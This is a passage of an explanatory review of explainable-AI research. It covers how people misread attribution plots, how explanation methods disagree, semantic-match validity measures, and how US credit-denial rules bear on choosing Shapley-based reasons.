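| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit values to a chart | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the model with a fairer one | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making the same model's bias harder to notice | −0.27 | +0.20 |

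The last row is a warning, since a developer could use a chart's design to win trust that the model doesn't deserve.

Kaufman and colleagues found a much larger difference when they compared participants' views of individual decisions. Trust was higher (d = 1.26) and perceived bias lower (d = −0.98) when participants thought that the model would give them a loan or would be right to refuse them one. This is consistent with confirmation bias, but participants answered these questions after seeing each explanation, so those who already trusted the model may have been more inclined to say that its refusal would be right. Wanting a loan also reflects self-interest, not a belief about how the model works.

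Expectations may also have worked in the other direction. Some participants considered even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing gender in the list may have primed people to look for bias.

Results on automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine over one's own judgement, are just as mixed. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) reviewed 37 studies and found that some reported strong automation bias and others little or none, even among subject experts. Explanations that raised users' confidence in one system raised doubts in another. Ziadeh and Knoche attribute these differences to poorly described tasks and too little testing with the systems' intended users. It is therefore unsafe to assume that an explanation will push users in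 a particular direction without testing it with those users on that task.

### Whether the remedies work

In the property study, every expert stated their beliefs in euros before seeing an explanation, and they still gave less weight to explanations that conflicted with those beliefs. Stating expectations first is often suggested because the record stops users from later persuading themselves that they expected the heatmap all along. The study had no group that skipped this step, so we can't tell whether stating a belief reduced the bias, left it unchanged or strengthened it by committing people to a number.

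Chen and colleagues note that people may be less likely to follow an AI system if they give their own answer just before seeing its prediction. They didn't test this, and separated the two stages of their study partly to avoid it. They also cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that slowing users down or otherwise making them think led to more appropriate reliance on AI, though users liked the system less. Neither point is about confirmation bias. A user who commits to a wrong answer and then follows the AI less will keep the wrong answer more often.

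Bauer and colleagues suggest that managers openly discuss explanations that conflict with their employees' views and present the arguments for those explanations. This addresses the resistance they measured, but they haven't tested it. A user test of PCNN's display of rival species, described earlier, gave mixed results.

Semantic match goes further than stating an expectation, because it checks the expectation against many explanations. The user writes a hypothesis with two parts: A, which says when it applies, and B, which says what the explanation should then look like. In the earlier example of the zebra crossing, A is the presence of a pedestrian and a crossing, and B is the crossing's 80% share of the score. The simplest measure is

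validity = P( explanation fits B | case fits A )

Two models can have the same validity even if one's explanations vary much more than the other's. Suppose one model's explanations for five photographs attribute 78%, 79%, 82%, 83% and 84% of the score to the crossing, and another's attribute 5%, 10%, 82%, 90% and 99%. Validity is 60% for both. Cinà and colleagues therefore add a measure of coherence, the median distance between the explanations and a reference explanation that fits the hypothesis. With the 82% photograph as the reference, the median distance is 2 percentage points for the first model and 17 for the second.

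They also measure discrimination, which is how well an explanation's distance from the reference predicts whether the case fits the hypothesis. A low value would mean that similar explanations don't indicate similar behaviour. But the distance and the label for whether the case fits both come from the explanation, so a high value results partly from how the measure is defined and doesn't show that the explanation is faithful to the model.

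For that, Cinà and colleagues use data whose pattern they know. In one test, the outcome is positive when

x₁x₃ − (1 − x₃)x₁ + x₂ > 0

where x₃ is either 0 or 1. When x₃ is 0, the first two terms reduce to −x₁, so a negative x₁ pushes the outcome up. The hypothesis is that SHAP will give x₁ a positive score whenever x₁ is negative and x₃ is 0. If the hypothesis fails, either the model hasn't learned the pattern or SHAP hasn't shown it, and the match alone doesn't reveal which.

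Another test uses computer-generated pictures of four to nine coloured shapes and a network that judges whether the red one is big or small for its surroundings. One hypothesis is that the red shape receives at least 10% of the total score when the network is right. This threshold should be compared with the shape's area, because randomly scattered scores would also meet it whenever the shape filled a tenth of the picture.

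These experiments show that the procedure can turn an impression of a few heatmaps into a number and can be applied to tables, images and text. They test models and explanations, not people, so they don't establish that following the procedure gives users more accurate beliefs. Users still choose the hypothesis, so, as with TCAV, they may never test for a feature they don't already suspect.

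## Surveys and case studies of professional use

Most of the evidence on how often professionals use explanations at work, and on what they do when one looks odd, comes from interviews, surveys and a few individual cases. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiments described so far, but those experiments don't answer either question, because researchers chose the explanations and set the tasks.

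### Data scientists reading attribution plots

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) observed data scientists in conditions close to their ordinary work. They first asked six data scientists at a large technology company what problems they had when building models. They then planted six such problems in a set of US census records and gave 11 data scientists the records, a model that predicted income, and plots explaining the model. Five participants had SHAP plots for a model made of decision trees. The other six had a generalised additive model, whose own curves show exactly how it uses each feature.

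For one of the planted problems, the researchers replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, so the predictions jumped at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed anything wrong. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems, even though the researchers gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion. Participants rated their confidence in understanding the plots at 5.6 out of 7.

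The plots correctly showed that the model had learned that 38-year-olds earn more. A faithful but implausible explanation should prompt a developer to investigate, but some participants explained the oddity away. One said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Another ran a separate statistical check on age, which agreed with the SHAP plot because it used the same damaged records, and concluded that all was good.

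Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience, using the same data and models. About half saw plots with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. They were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it no less ready for use. Across all groups, about two thirds rated the model's readiness above neutral. One person who saw rearranged SHAP plots wrote that education, marriage, race and full-time work together indicated a high income, "which makes actual sense".

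Only 5.6% of those surveyed accurately described the scores plotted in a local explanation, and 54.6% did not understand them at all, often mistaking them for the model's predictions. People with more machine-learning experience read the plots more accurately and were less willing to deploy the model.

In a follow-up, Kaur et al. (2024) cite several other studies in which people misused or over-trusted such tools. But the participants in the 2020 study had not built the model and would not be held responsible for its mistakes. People who know their own data might notice a jump at 38 sooner. Kaur and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up may not have been realistic enough.

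### When two methods disagree

For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at three US technology and finance companies. Twenty-two said they almost always use more than one explanation method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often found that the methods disagreed. The participants answered from memory, and they were enthusiasts recruited through their companies' explainable-AI groups and mailing lists.

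The data scientists did not expect the scores themselves to match, since LIME and SHAP measure different things. They saw a conflict when two methods put different features at the top (84% of them), gave a top feature opposite signs (76%) or ranked the top features in a different order (72%). Krishna and colleagues turned these complaints into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists ÷ k

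Rank agreement counts a shared feature only if it has the same position in both lists. If one method's top three features are income, debt and age, and another's are debt, income and savings, feature agreement is 2/3 and rank agreement is 0.

Krishna and colleagues compared six feature-attribution methods. For a network that sorted news by topic, rank agreement over the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP ranked large regions in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.90. The correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, was 0.001. Two methods can disagree in this way without either being wrong, because each describes the model's behaviour in a different neighbourhood of the input.

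In a second study, 25 people, 12 of whom had also given interviews, saw pairs of conflicting explanations for a network that rated criminal defendants' risk of reoffending. They said which explanation they would rely on and why. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- One method was better in itself, because of its theory or because it was newer (33%).
- One explanation fitted their intuition better (32%).
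- LIME and SHAP suit data in tables (23%).

None of these reasons is evidence about what the network used. When participants thought a pair disagreed, they chose KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the cases where it was offered and gradient times input in only 7.0%.

Choosing by intuition also weakens the evidence that an explanation provides. Take the sensitive method from the bird example near the start, which highlights the bird 90% of the time when the classifier uses the bird and 30% of the time when it uses the background. Suppose a user runs three such methods, with independent errors, and keeps any map that highlights the bird. The chance of getting at least one such map is

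classifier uses the bird: 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%

classifier uses the background: 1 − 0.7³ = 65.7%

The user's confidence that the classifier uses the bird should then rise from 50% to only 60%, whereas a map from a single method would have raised it to 75%. Real methods share assumptions, so their errors are not independent and the gap is smaller. But a user who shows a colleague only the map they kept can mislead that colleague unintentionally, because the colleague has no way of knowing about the other maps.

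Krishna and colleagues found that 14 of 19 people said they had met conflicting explanations in their everyday work. Seven of the 14 relied on personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method or the one with the best documentation. Five described no clear way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring how well each explanation fitted the model. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of participants used ad hoc rules or were unsure what to do, therefore refers to 12 of 14 people. Their answers may also be incomplete, since someone who prefers an explanation because it fits their expectations may believe they chose it for theoretical reasons.

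*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree. Users would no longer have to choose between conflicting explanations, but agreement would not show that the explanations are right. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, attribution methods agreed fairly well with one another but poorly with the measured effects.

### Choosing the reasons for a credit denial

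Under a US law dating from 1976, a lender that refuses someone credit must tell them the principal reasons. *Comment for 1002.9*, the official interpretation by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates this area, requires the stated reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored" and does not allow the lender to leave out a principal reason. If the age of the applicant's car was a reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to creditworthiness. A plausible reason therefore doesn't satisfy the rule unless it is also faithful to how the decision was made.

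The rule doesn't require much detail. A notice can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help.

These duties survived recent changes to lending law. The CFPB said in 2022 that lenders who use complex algorithms must still give accurate reasons. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the rule stayed the same. *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the CFPB decided to stop using statistical evidence of unintended discrimination under this law. The change took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). Shanklin and colleagues confirm that the change left the notice requirements in place.

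Their paper examines a procedure for choosing the reasons, which researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed and for which the bank later sought a patent. It has four steps:

1. Group related features into factors that a notice can name, such as credit history.
2. Choose a reference profile that the model would approve. This is the baseline.
3. Calculate each factor's Shapley value, which is its share of the difference between the refused applicant's score and the reference's.
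4. Name the factors with the largest shares.

The law gives some guidance on the reference profile. The CFPB describes two acceptable methods, both of which identify the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average, either of applicants at or just above the passing score or of all applicants. Shanklin and colleagues favour a reference close to the approval line, because the notice should show where the applicant fell short of approval. The bank's procedure allows this, but its published illustration uses a profile at the favourable 75th percentile of every predictor.

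The choice of reference can change the reasons. Suppose an applicant scores 20 points for credit history and 30 for existing debt. If people just above the line average 35 and 40, the applicant's larger shortfall is in credit history, at 15 points compared with 10 for debt. If the favourable profile scores 40 and 60, the larger shortfall is in debt, at 30 points compared with 20 for credit history. The rule supports the closer reference but doesn't require it, since comparing with all applicants is also acceptable.

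The procedure fits the rule well when the model is a traditional scorecard, which adds up separate points for each factor. Each factor's contribution, in points, is then

contribution = reference's points for the factor − applicant's points for the factor

Using the average points of applicants near the approval cutoff as the reference gives the CFPB's first method. The CFPB also accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either of its two examples.

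Complex models can also contain joint effects, which the rule does not address. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high utilisation (the share of available credit already in use) raise an applicant's log-odds of default by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments and recent credit inquiries raise it independently:

| Factor | Shapley-type score | Improvement if only this factor changes |
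|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High utilisation | 2 | 4 |
| Late payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would list late payments and inquiries, although changing either of the other factors would help the applicant more. If the utilisation figure in the credit file were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it. A notice with four reasons would list all the factors in this example, but a model may use more factors than a notice has room for.

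Ranking the factors by the last column would not always work either. If an applicant has two bad factors and either one alone is enough for a penalty, neither gets credit, as with the two warning signs in the fraud model. The rule requires the actual principal reasons but doesn't specify how to rank factors that act jointly. Shapley-type scores divide a joint effect among the factors without counting it twice, but Shanklin and colleagues point out that a notice doesn't report amounts. A lender would still have to justify using those shares to decide which reasons to disclose.

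The case is an analysis of one proposal. It doesn't show how lenders choose reasons in practice, or what applicants do with them.

### Testable hypotheses or simpler models

A lender could avoid the problem of joint effects by using a model that has none. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged developers more generally to choose interpretable models. Kaur and colleagues summarise her objection to post-hoc explanations as being that they may not faithfully represent the model. With an additive scorecard, the lender can read each factor's contribution directly from the model, without a separate explanation method that might get it wrong, but still has to choose a reference to measure the contributions against.

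Simple models can be almost as accurate as complex ones on data in tables, although lower accuracy is the usual objection to them. Kaur and colleagues found that an additive model was 90.7% accurate and a model made of decision trees was 90.4% accurate. Krishna and colleagues found that logistic regression and a neural network were both 84% accurate on defendants' records. On credit records, logistic regression was 74% accurate and the network 70%, but with only 200 test records this gap could be due to chance. These comparisons don't cover photographs or long texts, where simple models perform much worse.

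Oh defends post-hoc explanations as a source of hypotheses for researchers to test by other means, because an explanation that is only roughly right can still suggest something worth checking. Oh's example is a 2024 study by Klein and colleagues, who trained models to detect type 2 diabetes in images of human pancreas tissue. Guided by attribution methods, they measured the distance from islets (clusters of hormone-producing cells) to nearby fat cells and found that it was significantly shorter in people with diabetes.

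This result is evidence about diabetes, but it doesn't show whether the model used the fat. The islets would be just as close to fat cells if the model had ignored the fat and the maps had marked it for some other reason. To confirm a hypothesis about a model, researchers have to test the model itself, as Neuhaus and colleagues did with photographs of feeders without hummingbirds. The newsgroup classifier, for which LIME gave the word "Posting" a high score, could be tested similarly by deleting the message headers and checking whether the predicted labels change.

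The jump at age 38 is a modest example of a plot leading people to a real fault in a model. Four participants were right to grow suspicious, because the researchers had planted the fault. However, those four included users of both tools, and seven others looked at the same kind of plots without noticing the problem.

Oh admits to relying mainly on one case. A single success can show that an explanation is able to suggest a good hypothesis, but not how often this happens. To measure that, researchers would have to record every hypothesis they took from an explanation, including the failures, and compare the success rate with that of hypotheses from other sources.

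In reply to Rudin, Oh argues that interpretable models simplify the world, much as post-hoc explanations simplify a model, and that scientists accept simplifications they can check. This is a reasonable defence of post-hoc explanations for a diabetes researcher, who can check the explanation against tissue. It helps a lender less, because the lender has to report what the model scored. A scorecard may be wrong about who will repay a loan, but it shows exactly how it scored an applicant.

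People can still misunderstand interpretable models. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with the additive model read its plots more accurately and with less effort than people with SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the model when the feature names were wrong. But the participant who said the jump at 38 "makes sense" was using the additive model.
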